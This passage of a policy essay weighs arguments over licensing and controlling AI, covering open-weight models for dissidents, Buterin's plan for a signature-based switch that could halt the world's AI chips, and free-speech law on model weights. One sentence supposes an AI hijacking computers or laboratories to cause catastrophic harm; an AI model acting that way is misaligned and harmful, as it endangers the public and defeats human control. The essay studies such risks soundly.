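The letter's customers are mostly businesses, but *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Gladstein 2026), an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, is about activists, who have more to lose. Alex Gladstein has spent two years working with the Human Rights Foundation to help them use AI. He asks readers to imagine a dissident, perhaps in Iran, India or Thailand, who has one night to plan a protest and needs an AI model to do it. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read what she types. Her government can ask the company for it, and a spy or a rogue employee can steal it. If she runs an open model on her own laptop, the company that made it has nothing to hand over. Closed models also usually require a credit card from a trusted bank, which, Gladstein writes, excludes billions of people.

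His argument is mainly about expected persecution. The danger is that the authorities will get the dissident's plans and that she may die as a result. If she knew that her government would never ask for the plans and that nobody at the company would ever look at them, most of the argument would no longer apply.

But she cannot know this, so exposure does some harm by itself. She has to decide what to type before she finds out who will read it, and she may give up on the protest even if nobody would ever have looked. Carter and Kramer would explain this by the chance of prison, and Pettit by the state's power to demand her records. Gladstein doesn't need to choose between these explanations, because he is writing about governments that do persecute people.

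On either reading, the power that threatens her belongs to her own government and to the AI company, not to an American licensing office. The office's officials could mean well, stop only models that really were dangerous, and still deprive her of the one she needed. As an objection to licensing, then, Gladstein's argument is about predicted harm to bystanders, and its strength depends on which models the office would cover. He admits that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the assistants that activists need. A rule for frontier models would affect activists directly if they need a model near the frontier, but not if one that fits on a good laptop is enough.

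*Openness in AI development* (Giandana Gigena, 2026), a post from the digital-rights group Access Now, makes a related case. It describes projects meant to show that openness can increase people's agency over AI, and in the subtitle Access Now promises "long-term independence". This language is closer to Stallman's than to Nvidia's, but the argument still depends on what openness does. Someone could value agency and doubt that downloadable weights provide much of it.

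Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, asks whether people will own or rent the technology they depend on, a contrast that gives O'Reilly's *Owners, Not Renters* (2026) its title. In housing, tenancy law can stop a landlord from evicting people at will, and similar rules could stop an AI company from cutting off customers or reading their data without good cause. Those rules might satisfy someone who objects to arbitrary power, but they would not satisfy Stallman, who thinks people should not have to rent at all.

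### Weights without chips

One reply to open-source advocates is that open weights only move power from the companies that train models to the companies that own chips, because someone who owns a model may still have to rent the machine that runs it. Scott (2026), in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, takes a similar view of the industry's dispute, arguing that two seemingly contradictory letters point toward the same future. Nvidia's role gives the reply some force. It sells the chips and, Gladstein reports, has bought Hugging Face, a leading site for downloading open models and another signatory of the July letter.

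The reply seems to go too far, given what the hardware costs. The largest version of Llama 3.1 takes up 810 gigabytes, so running it requires at least 11 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Few people own that many, but anyone can rent them for $22 an hour, at $2 per chip. Training the model would cost about $50 million at the same rate, so users of open weights avoid that expense and pay only to run the model. They can also take the same file to another data centre if theirs raises its prices or objects to their work, whereas a customer who falls out with the supplier of a closed model loses the model. Still, anyone who rents chips needs some chip owner's permission. Kuhn and Stallman write that "A choice of masters is not freedom," so having several owners to choose from would not satisfy them.

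The July letter calls on policymakers to expand access to computing for start-ups and researchers. If the government provided that access, those groups would depend on whoever allocated it. Gladstein hopes capable models will run on people's own devices, but says this is still at an early stage.

Howard, who warned in 2023 of a feudal future in which an elite few own the computing power, proposed that volunteers train models together on the graphics cards in their gaming computers. Volunteers had already pooled home computers to search for signals from extraterrestrials and to simulate proteins. The number of cards is not the main obstacle. If a good gaming card does a tenth of the useful work of the data-centre chips in the earlier example, 250,000 cards could perform 10²⁶ operations in the same four months. The trouble is that they have to keep exchanging results. Over a home connection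 that sends 100 megabits a second, one copy of Llama's weights would take 18 hours:

(8.1 × 10¹¹ bytes × 8 bits) ÷ (10⁸ bits per second) ≈ 65,000 seconds

Chips in a data centre exchange comparable amounts of data every few seconds, so volunteers would need training methods that exchange far less. Howard's answer also weakens his main argument. The more easily gamers can train a leading model in defiance of a licensing law, the less likely the law is to leave a few companies in control of AI.

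In *AI Sovereignty*, Butterfield (2026) looks to "full stack" open source, which extends openness beyond the model to the other layers it depends on. Stallman would probably approve, since he thinks the reasoning behind free software also applies to circuit diagrams. His movement could write its own operating system because programmers needed only ordinary computers and could copy the result for almost nothing. A chip design is just as easy to copy, but making advanced chips takes a factory that costs billions of dollars.

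## Defensive acceleration (d/acc): limits on who may hold control

Vitalik Buterin, creator of the Ethereum blockchain, shares the open-source advocates' fear that a few people will end up controlling AI. He also fears AI itself, and in 2023 he put the chance of a terrible outcome, such as human extinction, at around 10 percent. Because he has both fears, he can't reject every control on AI or simply accept whichever works best. His answer is defensive acceleration (d/acc), a programme to speed up technologies that protect people without putting anyone in charge of them. In 2025 he added an emergency plan that would let international bodies switch off most of the world's AI chips for a year or two.

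### Defence without a protector

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) sorts technologies by whether they make it easier to attack people or to defend them. He defines attacking broadly, as acting against people's interests in a way they feel they must respond to, so it covers scams as well as missiles. Physical defence includes infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains fail, and biological defence includes air filters, cheap tests and vaccines that people can make locally. He separates "cyber defence", where everyone can agree who the attacker is, such as a thief breaking into a digital wallet, from "info defence", where they can't, as with misinformation. For info defence, he admires Community Notes, the system on Twitter (now X) that favours corrections approved by users across the political spectrum.

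Decentralisation is part of the goal because people who cannot protect themselves need a protector. Where attack is easy, Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, expects a constant risk of catastrophe or of a self-appointed protector who stays in power permanently. Easier defence makes looser government possible. He thinks Switzerland's mountains are part of the reason it has been able to leave so much power to its cantons and referendums. By the same reasoning, a country that could detect and contain an engineered virus within weeks would have less need for an official who can block AI models that might help someone design one.

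Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, welcomes d/acc but expects difficulty in separating defensive technologies from offensive ones. Countries with nuclear weapons often describe them as defensive, and a group could kill people by withholding a vaccine, though that doesn't make the vaccine offensive. Buterin accepts that some cases are unclear, and replies that "freedom" and "equality" have unclear cases too. That is a fair defence of d/acc as advice on what to build, but it would help a licensing office less, because the office would have to rule on models that find software flaws equally well for people who patch them and people who exploit them.

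### What Buterin fears from a single controller

Buterin thinks AI could remove an old limit on rulers' power. The rulers of large empires had limited attention and had to work through local officials, so opponents always had places to hide and regroup. OpenAI served over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and he fears that similar tools would let a political elite of 500, or a board of five, keep a whole country under control. Robot soldiers would not refuse orders, and a regime with enough surveillance might then last forever.

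All of this is prediction, mostly of abuse. Buterin also complains of "far too many plans to save the world" that give a small group extreme and opaque power in the hope that they will use it wisely. His doubt about that hope seems to be another prediction, but his objection to opacity does not. He criticises OpenAI's board as undemocratic and unaccountable because, when it tried to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, it acted on secret information and would not explain itself. That complaint would be fair even if the board had been right about Altman, so it is an objection to arbitrary power.

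Buterin comes closest to Pettit's example of a kindly master when he discusses science fiction. He asked people to name a future with superintelligent AI that they would want to live in, and by far the most common answer was Iain Banks's *Culture* novels. Banks's humans live in comfort for about 400 years, looked after by AIs called Minds. Buterin doesn't want this world even though the Minds treat people well, because they are completely in charge and the humans are little more than pets. Part of his objection is that people would have nothing useful left to do, which could also happen to people with no master. He is also objecting to rule by AI, which some supporters of licensing are trying to prevent.

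In the month he published the essay, Buterin ran nine small polls asking whether people would rather have one body monopolise highly advanced AI with a ten-year head start, or delay it by ten years for everyone. Delay won all nine, whether the monopolist was a company, a government or a multinational body, and won seven by at least two to one. He concluded that licensing schemes meet resistance because people don't want anyone to monopolise something so powerful. He also wondered whether people would prefer a ban on extremely advanced AI combined with compulsory open source for everything else, which nobody who made a rights claim against licensing could accept.

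Nielsen points out that Buterin's followers tend to want alternatives to state-run money, so their dislike of central control is unsurprising. Somebody would also have to enforce a ten-year delay, and the respondents did not have to say whom they would trust to do it.

### Regulation for people who distrust governments

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin in 2024 for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, suggested that disputes over whether AI will go rogue are often really about whether to trust authority. Buterin agreed, and said distrust of authority goes well beyond libertarians. Many people might accept their own government taking over the world, but he asked them to imagine that a major government picked at random did so instead. This makes a bad ruler more likely, so the thought experiment tests whether people expect abuse, not whether they dislike power as such.

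By then Buterin had lowered his estimate of a terrible outcome to 8 or 9 percent, mainly because AI had advanced less in the past year than in the year before. He favoured exempting any model that runs on realistic consumer hardware, because the main benefits of open models, such as privacy and assurance that nobody will withdraw or alter the service, only exist when people can run the models themselves. For larger models, he liked the British government's approach at the time, which was to develop the ability to test models before regulating them much. He said a government that acts too early will have raised a false alarm and made enemies.

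He also thought people want "bright lines", limits clear enough to reassure them that officials won't use AI safety to pursue other goals. Nuclear inspectors, for example, have intrusive powers, but only over nuclear programmes. Buterin admitted that such a line is very hard to draw for AI. Wiblin could not think of a useful safety policy that would also satisfy people who trust no authority.

### Liability first

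Buterin found the criticism from people who work on AI safety most compelling. They argued that better air filters and software would be enough if strong AI were 50 years away, but that it might be three years away, with superintelligence three years after that. In that case, they said, the world would also have to slow down the dangerous work. In January 2025, Buterin conceded that his first essay had offered no specific way to do this, and he set out what he would support in "the least convenient world", where the risk is high and superintelligence might be five years off.

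He was wary of ordinary regulation. He objected that legislators had fitted California's SB 1047 too closely to the AI of the day. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just trained a leading model for about $6 million, far below the bill's $100 million threshold. He did not think the bill threatened open source, because its cost thresholds spared nearly all open models. He also thought that militaries were the most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligence, and that governments would exempt their own militaries.

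His first choice is therefore liability, which lets people who suffer harm sue whoever caused it. He would start with users, because they decide what the AI does. If users had to pay for damage, they would want tools that follow their instructions, and developers would have less reason to build systems that act on their own. Starting with users would also give companies less reason to close their models, demand identification or block access from some regions.

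Many users could never pay for a catastrophe, so Buterin would extend liability to deployers, who offer AI as a service, and developers, who build it. Neither rule works well for open-weight models, but he thinks this is tolerable, since the most powerful models will probably be closed. He treats liability as a tax on control, so that people who keep control of what they build must use some of that control for the public's benefit. He would also consider making the owners of computers or laboratories liable if an AI hijacked their equipment to do catastrophic harm, which would push them to secure that equipment.

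Liability suits someone who dislikes arbitrary power because nobody needs permission, public law sets the standard, and defendants can contest the claim in court. But like all punishment after the fact, it comes too late for a harm society can't absorb, as supporters of advance control point out.

### The soft pause, step by step

If liability were not enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. He suggests either registering AI hardware and verifying its location or using a more advanced scheme that would work as follows.

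1. Manufacturers put a trusted security chip into industrial-scale AI hardware, but not into consumer devices.
2. Once a week, three major international bodies each issue a digital signature. At least one of them must have no military affiliation.
3. The hardware keeps running only if it receives all three signatures.
4. In an emergency the bodies stop signing, and the machines stop when the last week's signatures run out.

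The signatures would not name any device, so the three that keep one machine running would work for every other machine. Buterin concludes that there would be no practical way to authorise one device without authorising them all, but this seems to depend on the signatures being public. Otherwise, the bodies could send them privately to one favoured data centre, whose owner would have every reason not to share them. The chips could prevent this by also demanding cryptographic proof that the signatures were on a blockchain, where anyone could copy them, but Buterin mentions this as an optional extra.

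The target is below 100 percent because he wants to leave consumer laptops and unwilling small countries alone. A laboratory left with a tenth of the 25,000 chips in the earlier example would need more than three years for the same training run:

10²⁶ operations ÷ (2,500 chips × 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second) = 10⁸ seconds ≈ 3.2 years

But the world has millions of such chips, so a government that gathered the ones still working could go faster. The pause would also stop far more than training. A hospital that rents a model from a data centre would lose access on the same day as the laboratory that caused the alarm.

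Buterin would build the switch only if he were convinced that the world needs something more "muscular" than liability. He would use it only if there were warning signs that near-superintelligent AI was starting to do things that risked catastrophic damage. He expects that the switch would do developers little harm before then. Pettit would disagree, because developers would be working by permission from the first week.

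Buterin would allow someone to have such control only if the danger were great enough, and his concern about power shapes the form of control he would accept. Someone concerned only with predicted harm would pick the most effective control and might well give it to one competent government. Buterin rejects a proposal of this kind from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wanted the United States to gain a decisive lead and then in effect force China to accept limits. If people need limiting, Buterin writes, it is better "to limit everyone on an equal footing". He holds this view partly because he expects any system that can make exceptions to make them for militaries, which is again a forecast.

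### Whether an all-or-nothing switch is still arbitrary power

If it worked, the design would remove officials' power to play favourites. They could not shut down a critic's data centre and spare a friend's, and a company that lost its chips would know that nobody had singled it out. The design also meets one of Kolodny's demands, that officials be subject to their own decisions, because the signatories' governments would lose their chips too.

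Buterin's all-or-nothing design would still let the signing bodies stop everyone. He doesn't say which bodies would sign, what rules would govern their refusals, how long they could keep refusing or where anyone could appeal. Pettit's doorkeeper could shut any door at his own discretion. The signing bodies could only stop everyone at once, but because they could do so whenever they liked, this would still be domination on Pettit's account.

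Requiring three signatures sounds like a safeguard against any one body acting alone. It is a safeguard against one body keeping the machines on. Because all three must sign, any one of them can turn the machines off. Say that each body has a 0.1 percent chance in any week of failing to sign when it should, through error, blackmail or malice, and that the failures are independent. With 156 signatures needed in a year, the chance of at least one wrongful stoppage is

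1 − 0.999¹⁵⁶ ≈ 0.14

If two of the three signatures were enough, the yearly chance would fall to about 0.02 percent, but a real pause would then need two bodies to agree. Buterin's rule makes sense if he fears a failed pause more than an unnecessary one.

A refusal that applies to everyone can also hurt some more than others. The United States has more AI data centres than any other country, so a body that wanted to weaken the US could withhold a signature and accept some damage to other countries. A company that had just finished training a model would lose less than a rival halfway through.

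The FRONTIER Act has nearly the opposite strengths and faults. Its emergency orders can target one developer, but they expire, require a finding of imminent catastrophic risk and eventually go before a judge. Someone who mainly fears favouritism should prefer Buterin's switch, while someone who objects to arbitrary power should prefer the Act. Buterin's design doesn't rule out combining the two, with published criteria and a time limit on refusals, but a court that could order the bodies to sign would become a fourth holder of the switch.

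### Recipes for ruin

Nielsen's main worry, which he added to his notes a day after writing them, is that there may be undiscovered "recipes for ruin", technologies that are trivial to make and could destroy civilisation. He can see no way to govern these except by staying ignorant of them. He finds d/acc very sensible if they don't exist, but if they do, he considers it a good start that leaves out the main long-run problem.

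The soft pause doesn't fill this gap. Buterin expects that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today, and he calls both of his policies temporary stopgaps. People who fear surveillance can tolerate the scheme because it exempts consumer hardware. If a laptop could find a recipe for ruin, the scheme would not prevent it, and ending the exemption would require the control over personal computers that Buterin wanted to avoid.

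It is also unclear who would do the defensive work. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* argues that the programme depends on followers building only approved technologies and praising others who do the same. That culture would have to outlive all of them, and incentives often shape culture. Nielsen similarly argues that safety is a public good, which markets undersupply, and that Buterin had not said how to change the market. Liability is a partial answer, and Buterin's 2025 essay adds ways to fund public goods without a central planner. Neither would do much to restrain a government that wants offensive weapons.

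### Companies, governments and the debate with Verdon

Buterin's later statements focus more on companies. In an essay on the balance of power at the end of December 2025, he treated fear of big business, big government and the mob as justified, and looked for ways to spread control of technology as widely as its use. Early in 2026 he criticised Anthropic for complaining that open-source competitors lacked safety guardrails. According to a report carried by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, he asked why Anthropic should decide which safety measures are suitable, and saw a system in which "rules are crafted by the strongest." Better guardrails would not answer that objection, because it concerns Anthropic's right to judge. But he also feared that the attitude would make the world more dangerous, so here too he objected both to power as such and to predicted harm. In May, *Vitalik Buterin on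 Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) discussed "sanctuary technology", meaning systems that provide safety without taking away people's freedom, an idea close to his original programme.

Over these years, his estimate of the danger fell slightly, but he became more willing to plan for drastic control. He seems to have been persuaded more by an argument that time might be short than by any new evidence of harm, and his dislike of control by a few people did not change.

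Guillaume Verdon, founder of the chip company Extropic, is the best-known advocate of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, which calls for faster technological progress with as little central steering as possible. He and Buterin debated in a podcast episode that the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) reposted in April 2026. According to a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), they discussed whether anyone can or should guide AI development, how dangerous concentrated power is, and how openness and decentralisation affect who gains from stronger systems.

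Verdon's movement makes a serious case that, because nobody knows in advance which technologies will turn out well, it is better to let many firms try and let the failures die out than to have an agency choose. It also argues that slowing progress costs lives. Buterin agrees with much of this, and thinks American regulators have been far too slow to approve drugs and vaccines. From an e/acc standpoint, a switch that can stop the world's AI chips is also what a would-be tyrant would try to capture, and Buterin has reason to take that seriously, given his own fears. Verdon has a stake in this, since the switch could apply to Extropic's products.

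Buterin and Verdon disagree about whether competition will keep power spread out. Buterin has tried to keep it spread out in Ethereum, where one program, Prysm, once ran more than 70 percent of the network. It took deliberate effort to bring that share below 45 percent. He expects AI to be harder, because a system that can improve itself may turn a small lead into a large one. Nielsen is also very sceptical that several rival powers would stay evenly matched. Competition also weeds out failures only if somebody survives them. If other laboratories keep catching up with the leader within months, Verdon's position will look stronger and the case for a switch weaker. If one laboratory's lead keeps growing, anyone who shares Buterin's fears will have to choose between leaving it in control and giving someone else the power to stop it.

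## Civil-liberties groups: licensing as prior restraint on speech

Buterin doesn't say what rules would bind the bodies that could switch off the world's AI chips. American courts have long had to decide what rules bind officials whose permission people need before they can speak. Civil-liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which defends free expression and privacy online, draw on those rulings when they oppose controls on AI.

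The argument against licensing has four premises. The first is that computer code is speech, and the second is that model weights are like code. The third is that a law requiring a licence to release weights is therefore a prior restraint, a legal bar on speech before publication. The fourth is that courts presume that prior restraints violate the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects speech against the government. The third premise follows from the first two for a true licence, such as the one Sanders and Casar propose, but not for a duty to file reports. The other three need more examination.

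### Code as speech

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in a paper, in a program that fills less than four printed pages, and in English instructions. When he asked the State Department whether he could publish them, officials told him Snuffle was a munition and he needed an export licence for all three. Under later rules, posting such a program on the internet counted as exporting it, but printing it in a book generally did not.

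Bernstein sued and won in a federal district court in 1997. The case is still the leading one on encryption and free speech, according to MTSU's *Bernstein v. United States Department of States (District Court of California) (1997)*. Two of three judges agreed with him in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999). Judge Betty Fletcher reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to state ideas precisely, much as economists use graphs. The government replied that code can also make a computer do something, but Fletcher did not think a text loses its protection because a machine can use it. She added that a computer cannot run source code until another program translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that a processor executes.

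Judge T.G. Nelson dissented, arguing that most people who download encryption code want to encrypt their messages and that few could read the code if they tried. He would have let Bernstein argue that the rules wronged him as an academic, but would not have struck down the whole scheme.

Fletcher said explicitly that she was not holding all software to be expressive. That September a majority of the Ninth Circuit's active judges voted to rehear the case, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999), and Chief Judge Hug withdrew her opinion. The government then loosened its rules, and the full court never decided the question, but two other appeals courts did. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. In 2001 the Second Circuit treated a program for unlocking DVDs as speech but still upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted what the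 program did, not any idea it expressed. The first premise is therefore fairly secure, but it proves less than the slogan "code is speech" suggests.

### Whether weights are like code

No court has settled whether weights are speech, and Fletcher's reasoning is hard to apply to them. She protected source code because people write it for other people to read. Nobody wrote the 405 billion numbers in Llama 3.1 or can read them as a programmer reads Snuffle. The short program that runs them is ordinary source code, but it is of little use without them. Weights seem closer to object code. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, similarly argues that they work mainly as instructions to a machine.

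An essay in Lawfare defends the opposite view. It argues that language models are models of expressive activity and so have a claim to be "pure speech" themselves, but admits that this is contestable. Corbin Barthold of the think tank TechFreedom makes a related case for what the models produce. *AI and the First Amendment* (Barthold, 2026) argues that AI speech is speech, partly because the resulting legal regime is better than one in which the government decides what AI may say. This claim is about rights, but it rests partly on a prediction. It also doesn't settle whether model weights are speech, because a machine that produces speech, such as a printing press, isn't necessarily speech itself.

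Researchers have a better claim than most publishers because they share weights so that colleagues can check a result or study how a model works. Fletcher gave a similar reason in favour of source code, which other cryptographers could compile and test. But most people who download a model want to use it, and Nelson made the same point about encryption.

Opponents of licensing may not need this premise, because the Supreme Court has applied the First Amendment to things that are not speech, including newspaper vending boxes.

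### A power that nobody has abused

The city of Lakewood, a suburb of Cleveland, let its mayor grant or refuse yearly permits for newspaper boxes on public property, on any terms he thought "necessary and reasonable". The *Plain Dealer* sued without ever applying for a permit. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down these powers by 4 votes to 3 in *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co* (1988). It held that when a licensing law gives an official unbridled discretion over speech, a publisher can challenge the law without showing that the official has censored anyone. The city asked the Court to assume that the mayor would act in good faith, but Justice William Brennan replied that the doctrine forbids that assumption. The mayor had to give reasons for a refusal, but he could simply write that a box was not in the public interest, which would leave a court with nothing to check.

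This closely resembles Pettit's doorkeeper example. A mayor who approves every application could still refuse the newspaper at will, and the law is invalid however well he behaves. Brennan also said that the city could require permits if it adopted neutral criteria. The objection therefore holds even when the power is used well, but not when public rules constrain it, which makes it an objection to arbitrary power.

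The justices' reasons sound less like Pettit's, because both are predictions. One was that a newspaper that depends on street sales might endorse the mayor, or stop criticising him, to get its permit quickly. The other was that without stated criteria a court cannot tell an honest refusal from a vindictive one. If the mayor were fair and publishers were certain of it, they would have no reason to flatter him, and there would be no vindictive refusals to detect. Carter and Kramer could accept the whole doctrine on these grounds, since judges might ignore a mayor's character simply because they are bad at judging it and the next mayor may be worse.

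Brennan did quote an earlier opinion in which the Court said the danger of a censor's power lay in the "pervasive threat inherent in its very existence". But one of his examples suggests he cared how likely censorship was. An official could refuse a building permit for a new plant to punish an unpopular newspaper. Brennan would make the newspaper wait for actual misuse before suing, because building permits give officials few chances to censor. Pettit would say the newspaper is already under the official's power.

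A law is open to this kind of challenge if it is closely enough connected to expression, or to conduct commonly associated with expression, to create a real risk of censorship. A licence for newspaper boxes meets that test, unlike one for soft-drink machines. A licence to release language models might meet it even if weights are not speech. Officials could see a model's answers about politics before approving it, and a company that releases several models a year would have to keep applying, as the *Plain Dealer* would have had to every year. The government would answer that it screens for help with weapons and cyberattacks, not for opinions.

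Compute governance is harder to attack as prior restraint. Sanders's moratorium would stop data-centre construction, which is almost exactly Brennan's building-permit example. Export rules for chips also have little to do with a model's output.

The doctrine is awkward for defenders of open weights because it can be harder on a licence than on a total ban. In 1948 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that required police permission to use loudspeaker trucks. Seven months later it let another city ban the trucks completely, because under a total ban no official chooses among speakers. By the same logic, a flat ban on publishing weights above some computing threshold could escape the objection in *Lakewood*, while a vaguely worded licence could not, even if officials granted it to nearly everyone. The ban would still have to pass other First Amendment tests. Most open-source developers would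 much prefer the licence, but someone who shares Buterin's wish to limit everyone equally might prefer the ban.

### Licences with a deadline

Courts presume that prior restraints are invalid, but the government can overcome the presumption. In 1931 the Supreme Court gave the sailing dates of troopships as an example of information the government might stop a newspaper from printing. Supporters of licensing would put instructions for making a pandemic pathogen in the same category.

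A state can also license some expression routinely if its procedure is good enough. A Baltimore exhibitor showed the film *Revenge at Daybreak* without first submitting it to Maryland's board of censors. The state admitted that the board would have approved the film, but convicted him anyway. The justices reversed the conviction in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) but did not abolish film licensing. They allowed a state to demand advance submission on three conditions:

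1. The censor must either approve the film within a short, fixed time or go to court, and must prove there that the Constitution does not protect it.
2. Any restraint before the court rules must only preserve the status quo, for the shortest fixed period that allows a sound decision.
3. The court must reach a final decision promptly.

Maryland met none of them. In the only reported case that showed how long an appeal took, the first ruling took four months and a final ruling in the exhibitor's favor took six. Maryland's highest court had overruled the board in every reported case.

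These conditions make a censor's power less arbitrary. Brennan, who also wrote this opinion, again defended them with a prediction. He expected a censor to care less about free expression than a judge would, because a censor's business is to censor. Justice William Douglas, joined by Hugo Black, agreed that the conviction should be reversed but would have allowed no censorship "no matter how speedy or prolonged". For Douglas, a board that was quick, accurate and answerable to the courts would still wrong the exhibitor. That is a rights claim that would rule out any licence for protected expression, and the other seven justices did not adopt it.

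Fletcher applied both cases to the encryption rules. Officials judged each application by whether the export was "consistent with" national security and foreign policy, which she thought gave them boundless discretion. They had 90 days to decide or refer the application to the President, who had no deadline. Rejected applicants could not go to court.

The FRONTIER Act's emergency power is much better on all these points, since it has a defined risk, deadlines and eventual court review. But the developer has to bring the case, whereas *Freedman* puts that burden on the censor, and a provisional order may never reach a judge. If a court treated weights like films, the emergency power would probably fail as drafted. Congress could fix it by requiring the Secretary of Commerce to apply to a judge.

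### The EFF's mixed reasons

In June 2026 the Trump administration placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. In a post on 18 June, the EFF attacked the decision as a repeat of the dispute over encryption rules, which it had challenged in the 1990s. The comparison is weaker than the EFF suggests. Bernstein wanted to publish his own work, and Fletcher stressed that the case was about his right to speak, not the right of foreigners to hear him. Anthropic was selling access to models on its own servers, not trying to publish their weights, and the controls barred foreign nationals from using them. The EFF therefore has to argue that freedom of expression includes access to the best tools, which is a broader claim than any in *Bernstein*.

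The post contains several kinds of objection. The EFF predicts harm when it argues that export controls keep security teams from using the best models to find flaws, and abuse when it calls the controls "uniquely susceptible to abuse". Its complaint that the administration imposed them without "clear and fair standards" is about arbitrary power, and would hold even if officials had picked the right models. The appeal to code as speech could be a rights claim, but the EFF does not take it as far as Douglas would. It accepts that real cybersecurity risks may eventually justify limited regulation if the rules are "rational and evenhanded".

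The EFF also doubted that Mythos was much more dangerous than its rivals. If the EFF was wrong, the case for restricting Mythos would be stronger, but this would not affect the complaint about standards.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The EFF published its post alongside a brief in a lawsuit about a different power, the Pentagon's authority to exclude suppliers it considers a security risk. Anthropic's contracts prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days on 24 February 2026 to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered Claude's removal within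 180 days.

Five groups with varied politics filed the *Brief of Amici Curiae FIRE et al* (2026) in support of Anthropic in a California court: the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), the EFF, the libertarian Cato Institute, the industry group Chamber of Progress and the First Amendment Lawyers Association. The EFF and Cato describe the sanctions as retaliation for protected speech. That argument depends on the government's motive, because the sanctions would not have been retaliation if Hegseth had acted out of a real fear of sabotage, though they might still have been a bad decision. The groups were therefore objecting to abuse that they believed had already happened, not to the power to exclude suppliers.

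The EFF had endorsed a broader argument earlier in the case, that the government may not force a private company to rewrite its code to serve the government's ends. This comes closer to a rights claim, because fair procedures would not obviously remedy the wrong. If retraining a model counts as rewriting code, the same objection might apply to a licence that required a company to remove a model's dangerous abilities.

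In March, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) filed their own brief in Washington to explain why Anthropic's advocacy of limits on domestic surveillance mattered (ACLU and CDT 2026). They described how much data government agencies collect and the dangers of applying AI to it. Most of this is about what officials might do with AI, and someone who shares the worry could support licensing without contradiction. The ACLU has a longer record on licences for speech, having filed briefs on the winning side in both *Freedman* and *Lakewood*.

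The courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's conduct. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the department had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic and had denied it a proper hearing beforehand, though she accepted that the department may choose its own suppliers. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel exclusion under a different statute, finding "ample support" for the department's view of the risk.

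Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company objects that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence that they are hostile. It also warned that businesses could be punished for refusing Pentagon demands, as Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports. The first complaint is about arbitrary power, and the second is a prediction of abuse. Neither conflicts with Anthropic's own proposal to let the government block dangerous models, since a company can want officials to have a limited power. By 20 November the court had not decided whether to rehear the case, and Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s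 Case Next?*, that it probably would.

People who expect officials to abuse a licensing power can now cite Lin's ruling, which is better evidence than a general suspicion of government. But it is evidence about only one administration, and the appeals court's decision on the parallel exclusion supports the opposite view.

### A licence with First Amendment safeguards

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any licensing regime for model weights should have First Amendment protections, whether or not weights are speech. Vagle considers that question unclear, but thinks lawmakers who want to license weights should not wait for the courts to decide it.

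*Lakewood* and *Freedman* suggest what a licence with such protections might look like. The statute would list the abilities that justify a refusal, such as giving substantial help with making a biological weapon, and would exclude a model's opinions as grounds. A developer would submit the model some weeks before its planned release, as Brennan suggested distributors could submit a film well before opening night. The agency would then have a fixed time to approve the model or go to court, where it would have to prove its case and the judge would have to rule quickly.

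Supporters of licensing have reason to worry about this design. A film that a court wrongly allows can be withdrawn later, but published weights cannot, so an agency that misses a deadline can't undo the release. The burden of proof is less of an obstacle than it seems, because it depends on what the statute requires the agency to prove. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of enabling a catastrophe. An agency that had to prove a catastrophe was more likely than not would lose. If the statute allowed refusal for a material risk, the agency would only have to prove that risk. Secrecy is a harder problem, because the best evidence about weapons would probably be classified. If a judge heard it in private, the developer and the public would be less able to contest the decision.

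Safeguards like these would meet much of the EFF's objection, since the group asks for clear standards and evenhanded rules. The EFF would still want proof that the danger justified the burden. The safeguards would also answer Anthropic's complaint about unchecked power, but they would not satisfy Stallman or Douglas, who both object to needing permission at all.

The safeguards would do little to reassure people who expect harm from licensing that works as intended. Even if judges carefully reviewed every refusal, the law could still slow start-ups, as Nvidia and its co-signatories fear, or leave the strongest models with a few companies, as Howard fears. Buterin would probably ask whether the military also needed licences.

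Small developers would gain most from the rule that the agency must sue. Brennan noted that an exhibitor may have too little at stake in any one film to pay for a long lawsuit, so a censor's refusal is often final in practice. A volunteer who has fine-tuned an open model is in a similar position, while Google or OpenAI can afford to take the government to court.

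## Right-to-compute laws and the dispute over remote control of chips

Free-speech law does little to protect computing power itself, but some state legislators have proposed a separate right to own and use computers. In Washington, D.C., chip companies have been fighting over hardware that would let someone locate a chip or switch it off after it is sold.

### Montana's act

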